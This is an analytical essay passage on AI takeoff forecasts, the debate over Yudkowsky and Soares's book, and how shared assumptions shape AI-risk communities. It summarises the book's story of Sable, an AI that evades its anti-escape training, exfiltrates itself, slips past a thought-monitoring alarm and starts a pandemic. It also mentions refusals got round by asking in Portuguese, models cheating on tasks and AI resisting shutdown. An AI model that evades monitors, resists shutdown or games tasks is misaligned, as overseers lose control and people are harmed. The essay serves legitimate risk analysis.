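Part of his reason is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. He also mentions that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from spending about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day on AI coding agents during the summer, though this measures spending rather than results. He found the evidence from mathematics most persuasive. He grants that AI still shows little sign of asking deep new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want a method that works, and they can find one by trying many ideas and measuring the results. He cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier from ideas already available.

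Patel now thinks tasks with checkable results are central to progress in AI, though a year earlier he had thought them of minor importance. His new view depends on AI research being that sort of task. Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But Wu was talking about the skill of designing measures, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. Patel may well be right that AI can make rapid progress on existing measures, though it's less clear that this will be enough to take it past experts in every field.

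Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the essay on unfalsifiable stories, has changed his view less. In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Besiroglu expected the decisive advances in 2045 or later and didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible, though they expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. On 27 November 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He accepts that AI can improve AI, but says the evidence isn't strong enough to be confident that the loop would continue through many factors of ten with a fixed supply of computing power and data. His doubts concern returns, compute and duration, where the evidence is thinnest.

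Kokotajlo, who was debating Erdil, put the same chance above 50%. Both thought this wasn't a huge difference, and the arithmetic supports that view. Two results like the Olympiad bet would together have a likelihood ratio of 4, enough to take Erdil from 20% to 50%.

Christiano has also grown more worried. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about one chance in three that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers don't slow down. If superintelligence then doubled world output within a year, a four-year doubling would hardly have time to happen first, and the takeoff would be fast by his own test. He had always allowed for that possibility, so it wouldn't refute him, but he would lose the three-to-one factor.

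If several people revise their forecasts because of one report, and then because of one another, a reader who has already taken the report into account should treat their revisions as very little further evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people rethinking their dates in response to the METR report, and notes that plenty of sceptics remain. Häggström writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview gave him further reason to expect large changes within months.

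New predictions are more useful. An intelligence explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo over Erdil by at least 2.5 to 1, and the absence of one would favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo would presumably expect that too, so it won't help decide between them. Kokotajlo also thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research that year, and that forecast might help.

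## Does the case for AI catastrophe depend on an unstated assumption of rapid takeoff?

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid them in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*), everyone on Earth will die. This would apply equally to a superintelligence that took fifty years to arrive, so it doesn't seem to be a claim about takeoff. But several critics think the prediction is convincing only if AI improves suddenly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend that assumption.

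### Collier's argument

In *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) focuses on one sentence from the book: "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." The test is *alignment*, which means giving an AI the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares expect us to fail it because people rarely solve a difficult technical problem without learning from their mistakes.

Collier objects that developers can already learn from mistakes on today's AI. The argument therefore works only if today's systems are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing about it. She thinks that would require AI to jump from below human ability to above it. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she concludes that we get more than one chance.

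She counts two sentences about fast takeoff in Yudkowsky and Soares's introduction and says they never explain why they expect it. She thinks this matters for policy too. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and she thinks that proposal comes from very specific beliefs about how superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky responded to an early version of her review by saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she kept the criticism.

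Some of the confusion that followed comes from her terms. She defines fast takeoff as progress that is both rapid and sharp, which combines speed with a discontinuity. But she also says that fast, continuous progress would give us several shots, so by her own reasoning the book's argument depends on a discontinuity rather than speed alone. In her early version, she had pointed to a third assumption, an intelligence explosion, and called it "load-bearing for everything that follows".

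### One shot without a jump

Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025). He goes through the book's main claims and finds that most have nothing to do with the speed of takeoff. These are the claims that superintelligence is possible, that developers don't understand the minds they train, that training an AI to be nice doesn't reliably make it so, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Only the claim that we get one chance might depend on rapid takeoff, and Harms thinks it doesn't.

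He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Much of what we know about spacecraft is relevant, but we still get only one attempt, because a miss kills everyone. Similarly, we may learn something from an AI that tries to take over the world and fails, but that doesn't give us experience with AI strong enough to succeed.

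Harms is right that "one shot" doesn't imply "nothing to learn from". But his example also shows that it doesn't imply failure. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small, harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. If a dangerous asteroid appeared tomorrow, engineers would still have to deflect it on the first try, but they would have better odds than before that test. The size of the improvement depends on how closely the practice resembles the real thing, which is what Collier was asking about AI.

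If AI keeps improving, even gradually, there may be a first system that could defeat humanity. That system would be new by definition, since no earlier one could have done so, and this doesn't require a discontinuity. But it doesn't follow that methods that worked on its slightly weaker predecessor will stop working.

Harms gives what seems the best argument that safety lessons could fail to carry over even under gradual progress. An AI that has no chance of taking over gains nothing by plotting to, so it may never develop the habit. The first AI with a real chance could then behave quite differently, even if it's only a little more capable. But an AI that overestimates its chances, or thinks a small chance is worth taking, could try and fail, giving developers an early example to study. Harms himself says it's hard to call whether the first dangerous AI will be much like current models,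 which is a good reason to worry but not to be certain.

Kraus (2025) makes the same point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier alignment methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus says they don't make clear why there should be a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is past the point of no return. He suggests they may have in mind a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. The comparison with Mars assumes a clean break without giving a reason to expect one. Conditions there differ from those on Earth in many ways at once, while one AI model may differ only slightly from the next.

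### What happens to Sable

Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, an AI owned by a fictional company, Galvanic. The engineers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out that it can gain new skills by changing its own *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), gets around its training not to escape, and steals a copy of itself. It later starts a pandemic and takes over.

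A story can reveal its writers' assumptions, though it can't show how AI will develop. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept an intelligence explosion out of the takeover, and that Sable, the AI in their story, becomes vastly superintelligent only once it controls the planet. This is good evidence that they didn't think their case needed an explosion. Collier answered that the story still contains a jump, because overnight Sable gains a new ability and desire to escape.

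One reader told Collier that Sable differs from its predecessors only in degree. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Sable's thoughts are unprecedented and answer "Not really", since people had seen models in 2024 thinking about how to avoid retraining. Galvanic's engineers had made three technical advances, including letting Sable reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. The reader thought real models such as GPT-5 had improved on earlier ones through about as many advances of similar size. He also corrected Collier's statement that Sable developed this private form of reasoning by itself.

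She granted that the engineers had built it, but pointed to a later passage in which Sable's concepts drift from human ones and an alarm fails. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. It might work in both English and Spanish but miss a speaker who has started to think about electricity and air pressure. Another reader, who was generally sympathetic to the book, agreed that this amounts to a sudden jump in ability that breaks the monitoring, and that a more continuous story might not have included such a jump.

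Collier objected that if Sable is just a stronger version of earlier models, what people learned from controlling those models should help them control Sable. If it doesn't help, she argued, Sable must be different in some important way.

The dilemma isn't quite conclusive, because a safeguard can fail without any jump in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chatbots that companies trained in English, in late 2022, to refuse requests for drug recipes. In 2024, users found that asking in Portuguese helped to get around the refusals. The chatbots' intelligence hadn't changed dramatically. But people discovered the flaw with little harm done and could work on it. The example supports the claim that safeguards often fail in unexpected ways, but it gives much less support to the claim that no amount of such experience will be enough when a failure would be catastrophic.

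Kraus noticed a different mismatch in the story, between Sable's abilities and the world around it. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics. Yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague. Kraus thought these assumptions were already unrealistic in 2025, and even less plausible in a world where AI has reached Sable's level. METR tested at least one leading model before its release in 2026, though such tests might well miss the dangers of a model like Sable.

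### What Collier gave up and what she kept

Collier conceded in her reply to Harms that she should have written more carefully about an intelligence explosion. She had tried in several drafts to distinguish it from fast takeoff and from a radical discontinuity, but then chose the most extreme wording, which she agreed was inaccurate. She still held that the book's argument depends on "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the dangerous AI and earlier AIs.

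Collier's reason was the book's level of confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nothing anyone plans to do can work, not merely that present plans could fail. She would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She claims only that there is a fairly strong argument that gradual progress might save us, and that someone who claims certainty has to answer it.

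She also questioned Harms's definition, which includes the ability to take over the world. A misaligned superintelligence might not have that ability, because success depends on its opponents as well as on its intelligence. The plans in takeover stories often rely on advanced biology, and the biologists she had spoken to were very sceptical that it could work without many rounds of slow experiments. So AI might surpass human experts for a long time before it could defeat humanity, and what happened in between would depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

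Harms accepted much of this. He agreed that the book doesn't show that we would certainly die, and said he would be skeptical of a reader who became that confident by reading it. He had read it as an argument for why superintelligence will kill us, and thought Collier was criticizing it for not being an irrefutable proof. Another reader thought the book's standard was between the two: "obvious, unless we were to learn new surprising information". That is still a demanding standard, and years of work on increasingly capable AI would probably produce surprising information.

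Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, located the gap more precisely in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (Shlegeris, 2025). He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built with today's techniques in a world like today's. The broader claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can be reached by adding either of two assumptions. The first is that the world will still look much like today's when superintelligence arrives. Shlegeris argued this way himself until he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. The second is that even if the world is very different by then, with powerful AI in use for years and researchers far more experienced, these changes will not make a difference.

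He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second version and say almost nothing in its defence. This seems a better diagnosis than Collier's. A sharp jump would explain why experience with earlier AI doesn't help, but so could other things, such as alignment being so hard that even decades of practice wouldn't be enough. Someone who offers one of those explanations has to defend it, but doesn't need to assume a discontinuity.

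### Insufficient or irrelevant?

The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book for relying on a discontinuity in ability. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), replied that the argument doesn't depend on a jump just because the example story includes a mild one. He added that some jumps are bound to happen, and that even the pace we now call slow is fast enough to leave us effectively one chance, though with plenty of warnings beforehand. He also pointed out that the book is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so it needn't show that an intelligence explosion is likely. That answers the complaint that the book doesn't defend an explosion, but not Shlegeris's question about what people will have learned by the time someone builds superintelligence.

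Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, defended them in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), saying that they consider present safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. This corrects Collier, who had written that they think studying current systems can't teach us anything. But MacAskill replied that if the work helps, it is harder to understand their confidence that it won't help enough, even with assistance from advanced AI and extra time gained by keeping dangerous systems under control.

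One reader asked in return how MacAskill could be so confident that the work would be sufficient. He hadn't claimed to be, and he doesn't have to show that success is certain in order to doubt that failure is. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, and describes a range as wide as 1% to 40% as "high, but not extremely high".

MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in a single year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to something much larger. Yet he thinks we will probably avoid an AI takeover. Harms thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if progress is relatively slow. So their main disagreement can't be about the speed of takeoff.

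Speed still matters, though, and Collier was too optimistic when she said that fast, continuous progress would give us more than one shot. If researchers need six months to understand and fix a failure, then at MacAskill's pace AI would advance as much in that time as it now does in a year and a half to two and a half years. The lessons could be out of date by then, even though no single step was large. But Mowshowitz is hopeful about the years when AI is between the village idiot and Einstein, because AI at that level could help with alignment research. Mowshowitz thinks people can do a lot even in months if they use the time well.

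### The argument in four premises

The dispute is easier to judge with the missing steps filled in. For someone who builds a superintelligence in the next few decades, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, an AI will be able to defeat humanity if it tries.
2. If that AI is misaligned, it will try, and people will die out as a result.
3. Nobody will be able to correct the mistake afterwards.
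4. What people have learned from weaker AI by then won't be enough to align it.
5. Therefore, everyone will die.

The first three premises support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there is "one shot", and the fourth supports the conclusion that it will fail. A sharp discontinuity would strongly support the fourth premise, because people would have had nothing similar to practise on. Gradual progress weakens it without refuting it.

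Gradual progress may weaken the first premise too. One reader of Harms's post doubted that there would ever be a single "it" to align. He compared AI to genetically engineered people who become a little more capable with each generation. They might slowly come to hold most of the world's wealth and power, but no individual would conquer the world, and society could correct problems as they arose. Another reader replied that this amounts to denying that anyone will ever make a "sufficiently critical try", meaning one where we lose control of the world if alignment fails. If such a try comes, we still have to get alignment right the first time.

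Having several AI systems doesn't necessarily make things safer, either. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman machines waiting for the right day to act. "More than one shot" can also mean more chances to fail. If developers build ten systems capable of taking over, and each has an independent 5% chance of being misaligned and doing so, the chance that at least one takes over is about 40%. Gradual progress helps if most of the early failures are survivable.

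The table shows how confident someone has to be in premise 4, assuming the first three are true, to reach each conclusion. As before, "might" means 5%, "probably" means just over 50% and "certainly" means 95%.

| Conclusion | If premises 1–3 together have a probability of 80% | If they have a probability of 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone might die | About 6% | About 5% |
| Everyone will probably die | Just over 62% | Just over 51% |
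| Everyone will certainly die | Out of reach | About 97% |

The claim that AI might cause a catastrophe holds even if progress is gradual. It requires only a small chance that the lessons learned along the way will fall short, and Collier, Shlegeris and MacAskill all accept that there is such a chance.

"Probably" can also be defended, but it needs an argument that people will learn too slowly. Harms and Bensinger think they will. Another reader in the discussion thought AI's abilities would advance faster than alignment research, and described this as a "medium" call. That seems about right, because the claim depends on the relative speed of two kinds of research, and there are few good measurements of how fast alignment research is moving.

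"Certainly" is harder to defend. One defender summarised the book's case as a list of about ten occasions when safeguards or supervision failed unexpectedly, followed by the question of why we would get it right next time. Even ten failures in ten attempts wouldn't justify 97%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, puts the chance of another failure at 11/12, or about 92%. The record is also mixed. Collier pointed out that many safeguards have worked, and that companies could have prevented several well-known failures if they had made it a priority. Another reader answered that companies had released models they knew would cheat on tasks because they couldn't fix the problem in time. Both are right about their examples, and a mixed record can't support near-certainty by itself.

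So someone who wants to say "certainly" needs more than past failures. A sharp discontinuity would provide much of the missing support, if the other premises were also nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares could instead argue that alignment is too hard for any realistic amount of practice. They make part of that case by comparing it to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small errors can be disastrous. But engineers in all three fields have improved with experience, so the comparisons support "very difficult" better than "impossible to learn in time".

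The choice between "probably" and "certainly" also affects what people should do. Suppose the first three premises have a joint probability of 80% and the fourth, given those three, has a probability of 60%, for a total risk of 48%. If better safety research cuts the fourth to 50%, the total risk falls to 40%, which is a large benefit for a fairly ordinary programme. If the fourth premise is certain whatever researchers do, the same programme achieves nothing, and the only way to reduce the risk is to avoid building superintelligence. A person who puts the risk at 48% may still want a halt, but has good reason to pay for the research as well.

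## Do shared assumptions limit the alternatives that a community considers?

Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an assumption they barely defend. People often leave a premise undefended because nobody around them questions it. Many people who forecast rapid takeoff have spent years reading the same forums and talking to the same colleagues, and so have many of their critics. If either group shares a mistaken premise, more discussion within the group may not reveal it.

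### The option nobody thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls one version of this *the problem of unconceived alternatives*. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the true theory. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to do so. Darwin, for example, suggested that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same parts in the child. On this theory, the parent's body shapes the child's. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, and that he had trouble understanding this idea when his cousin Francis Galton proposed it.

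A missing option can distort a forecast even if the forecaster handles the evidence correctly. Suppose she considers two theories of AI progress, A and B, and thinks they are equally likely. A new result is ten times more probable on A than on B, so she raises A to about 91%. But she has overlooked theory C, which should have had a prior of 20% and predicts the result as well as A does. The correct probabilities are 62.5% for A and about 31% for C. More results of the same kind would rule out B without counting against C.

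Stanford's examples involve whole professions, including people who disagreed with one another, so a community's failure to consider an alternative doesn't prove groupthink. A critic who blames the community's shared assumptions has to show that outsiders were more likely to think of the alternative, or that members had some reason to ignore it.

### Who joins, and whom they believe

A community can agree on something simply because of who joins it. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument for rapid takeoff and it convinces 100 of them. Half of those 100 join a forum on the subject, along with 2% of the other 900. The forum then has 68 members, 74% of whom believe the argument, even though it convinced only 10% of the people who heard it and nobody pressured anyone to agree.

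The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk may be a real example of a community with shared assumptions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median attendee arrived believing there was a 40–60% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the median of 1,321 answers was 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but the wording also differed slightly, the Harvard audience chose from ranges instead of giving a number, and AI improved considerably in the two years between the surveys.

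When people who already hold a view are more likely to join a community, the share of members who agree with that view is poor evidence either way. The members can still be right, as immunologists are about vaccines, even though people who think vaccines work are more likely to become immunologists.

Members may also copy one another. Suppose a careful reader is twice as likely to accept an argument if it is sound as if it is flawed. If five such readers accept it independently, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 32. If one accepts it and the other four trust that person's judgement, the ratio is still 2. An outsider who sees five names under a statement usually can't tell which happened. Trusting an expert can be sensible, but the people who do it shouldn't count as additional experts.

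In January 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that these mechanisms had affected people who worry about AI. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into arguments against. People who find the case absurd usually move on to something else and have no reason to spend years on a rebuttal, so the best sceptical case may never get written. Believers can then answer newcomers' hasty objections and think they have answered scepticism.

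Sempere also felt social pressure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, and Soares had objected that this method underestimates the risk. Sempere thought his circle expected him to accept Soares's objection completely, but he wanted to give some weight to both views. He also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI, and suspected that they were responding to social rewards. But they may have been getting more worried before they moved, or may have learned something from the researchers they met there.

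His account is useful testimony, but he didn't measure any of this. He said that he was largely reacting to a worldview he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, and that perhaps nobody still held it. He took the danger seriously, putting the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, and objected mainly to estimates of 80% or more. One reader replied that plenty of people look for arguments against AI risk, though less thoroughly, and that an imbalance of effort matters less once both sides have found the main arguments. That is plausible for arguments about well-known scenarios, but less so for options that neither side has thought of.

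*Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* gives a more personal explanation. The writer, a former believer who worked in mathematics and computer science, already had good prospects of money and respect. The one thing left to want, the writer says, was "cosmic significance", which work on preventing extinction seemed to offer. This may well be true of other people too, but one person's account can't show how many.

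### When it helps to talk less

Copying can also affect what a group finds out later. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, simulates scientists choosing between an old treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment seems better, shares the results with some of the others, and revises their opinion using what those others report. If an unlucky run of results convinces everyone that the new treatment is worse, they all stop using it, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

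A simplified example shows how sharing results can affect whether a community abandons a good treatment. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 60%. Five teams each try the new one on ten patients, and will drop it if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than 25 of the 50 patients recover, in which case all five teams drop the better treatment. If each team looks only at its own patients, it has a 17% chance of dropping the treatment, but the chance that all five do so is only about one in 8,000. However, there is a 60% chance that at least one isolated team drops it, and seeing the other teams' results would probably have changed that team's mind.

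Zollman found a similar trade-off. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took longer. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he applied the idea to research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the doctor Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up on the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer's method couldn't reveal the bacteria responsible, which Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified in the 1980s. Zollman also found that a group can communicate freely and still avoid giving up on a correct theory too early if its members are stubborn, because some of them will keep testing an unpopular idea.

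Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that groups that communicated less were more accurate mainly when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data, and treatments that were almost equally good. On easier problems, groups that communicated freely were about as accurate and reached the answer sooner.

Research on AI safety is arguably a hard problem in this sense, since the field is small and clear results are rare. If everyone in the field gives up on an approach, they may never learn that it would have worked. Forecasting is different, because AI companies keep releasing new systems whatever people on a forum believe, and forecasters can learn from those systems even if they didn't expect them. Zollman's trap is therefore a bigger danger for kinds of AI that hardly anyone is building or studying. Whether any part of the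 AI safety community has fallen into it is an open question that simulations can't answer.

### Karnofsky and tool AI

The best-documented accusation that this community missed an option is in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, wouldn't recommend Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an *agent*, which acts in the world to achieve a goal, and ignored the possibility of a *tool*.

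Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the driver to decide. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and explains the answer to a person, while an agent calculates the action and carries it out. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can leave out the acting. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default because nearly all existing software worked that way. He also doubted that AI would have to improve itself to become powerful, and expected any software capable of serious self-improvement to be useful as a powerful tool already.

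When Karnofsky looked for the institute's answer, people referred him to two papers, but he thought both assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and classed the point about tools among the complaints that were "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". His admission is unusually good evidence that the institute had left an important premise undefended in public.

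In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that tools have hidden dangers of their own. For example, a patient might ask an AI that aims to give accurate predictions for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon. He then kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. An AI that instead aimed at good outcomes might tell people convenient lies. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

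He also denied that the institute had been negligent. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good hadn't thought of tool AI as the obvious solution, nor had the science-fiction writers Vernor Vinge and Isaac Asimov. The leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on the risks and didn't mention it. Other researchers each had their own favourite solution and thought the institute silly for not adopting it.

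This is a good defence against the charge that the institute was unusually closed-minded, since people who didn't share its assumptions missed the same option. But it also supports Stanford's more general worry, because all of these clever people overlooked something that a charity evaluator found obvious. An option that is easy to miss still deserves consideration once somebody has pointed it out.

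The AI systems that companies have built since then don't match either man's picture very well. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum user judged that "both were fairly wrong". The user wrote that AI had become far more general than supporters of tool AI expected, but was still "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the user, who had thought that so much general ability would require an agent. The first widely used chatbots did resemble tools, since they answered a question and then waited for the next one.

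The verdict about agency is now out of date, because companies have turned the same kind of model into agents that work for hours at a time. Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect this when he pointed out that most software acts without asking for permission, because human approval is too burdensome or adds too little. For example, a car corrects a skid without asking the driver first.

Both men also seem to have missed a third option, an AI that gets most of its general ability from imitating human writing. In Karnofsky's sketch of a tool and Yudkowsky's criticism of it, the AI is a program that searches for the action with the highest score. Whether an imitative model is a tool or an agent depends largely on the surrounding software, which can display a suggested command on a screen or run it automatically. Karnofsky was right that suggesting an action and carrying it out could be separate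 steps, but that also makes it easy for a company to join them.

### The move towards gradualism

In the years after Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* in 2018, opinion on LessWrong seems to have moved toward his view. In 2019 a user asked whether anyone had published rebuttals of the essay and of similar work by AI Impacts. Bensinger replied that his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known defenders of rapid takeoff, hadn't found time to write a thorough response. He asked people not to take this for agreement, and said it would be bad if people stopped working on the question until Yudkowsky had written something. The user looked through an earlier discussion that somebody had recommended, and found mostly clarifications, disputes about terminology, and intuitions without supporting arguments.

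Another user basically accepted the gradualist arguments but hadn't fully changed their mind because many people still believed in a fast takeoff. Deferring to those people would be reasonable if they had good unpublished arguments. But if many of them were also waiting for Yudkowsky, their number was very little evidence beyond his own belief. His long written exchange with Christiano appeared in 2021, more than three years after the essay.

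Around that time, a LessWrong user had the impression that gradualism had gone from a minority view on the forum to a majority one, though not an overwhelming one, mainly because of Christiano. Another person, who had disagreed with this user about other things, had roughly the same impression. The only data either could cite was a half-remembered poll in a forum thread. The shift probably happened, but nobody seems to have measured it properly.

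If people on LessWrong did shift toward Christiano's gradualism, that is evidence against the idea that they can't question their founders, since Yudkowsky started the forum and Christiano was contradicting him. It's less clear why they changed their minds. They may have found Christiano's reasons convincing, or started deferring to him instead of Yudkowsky. Language models also improved fairly steadily during those years, which gave people on the forum some independent evidence for gradualism.

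### Byrnes and the AI that isn't a language model

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that the newer consensus has a blind spot of its own. He estimates that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. When asked directly whether AI methods might change in important ways before then, he writes, many say "of course", but they answer every other question about the future as if no such change will happen. His description shows how people can sincerely deny holding an assumption and still rely on it.

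Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. He thinks the brain's method of learning is relatively simple, because a fairly small genome has to specify it, and that researchers will eventually discover something similar. A single gaming graphics card might then be enough to train a human-level AI. He thinks turning a seemingly irrelevant system into a superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, while *AI 2027* envisages millions of person-years.

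If Byrnes is right, takeoff could be extremely sudden even if AI never automates AI research. Most of the evidence on the five premises would then be of little use, because it concerns a different route to takeoff. Governments that monitor huge data centres might miss the takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that, without a conceptual breakthrough, such an AI would pursue its goals with no concern for people.

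Byrnes argues much more convincingly that the option exists than that it's likely. He explicitly declines to defend two of his most important claims in the post, that language models will never reach superintelligence and that the new kind of AI will need so little computing power. The brain shows that another way of learning is possible, but not that a small team will find it soon, and Byrnes himself guesses it will take 5 to 25 years.

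Some later evidence counts against Byrnes's view. One reader had asked whether language models could go beyond existing human knowledge by practising on problems with checkable answers, and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that AI trained this way can. But Byrnes's own test was whether AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, which is much harder to practise.

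Byrnes's critics on LessWrong engaged with the idea in detail. One argued in a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that developers could combine a brain-like AI with much more imitation than people use, which would make the takeoff more gradual. Another reader noted that several quite different designs perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that most gains come from scale rather than from any particular design. A third complained that Byrnes supported his most controversial claims only with intuition. The site's editors still promoted the post, and the person who announced this said the post had made them rethink parts of their strategy.

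The idea wasn't new either, and nobody had suppressed it. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an earlier LessWrong post, had already called it an "extraordinary claim" that present methods will scale up to general intelligence. But when one reader of Byrnes's post was asked why it had seemed so novel, the reader admitted that many of its points were old. With everyone else so focused on the dangers of language models, this reader had forgotten to think about other kinds of AI. It's only one person's experience, but it shows how people can lose sight of an option they already know about.

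### What the surveys found

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements and how familiar they were with terms from AI safety and machine learning. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded.

He found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

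| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Some AI systems may have a welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

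Some of these beliefs support one another, so the clusters alone don't show that anyone is following a crowd. For example, someone who thinks AI will have no goals has good reason to think it won't resist being turned off. The last row is more suggestive of crowd-following, since AI could be dangerous without having any welfare, or have welfare without being dangerous. Field describes support for this statement as similar across the groups, but the safety researchers' average is a full point higher. However, there were at most about ten of them, and he recruited most of them through a single fellowship programme.

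In the second row, the safety researchers were more confident in existing methods than the other experts, which fits Byrnes's complaint. But their average is only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree", so confidence in existing methods doesn't look like a near-universal assumption among them.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

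The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People may also have learned the terms because they were already worried. And 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some evidently knew the idea without knowing the term. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, which were three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. None had a clearly measurable effect on their opinions, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

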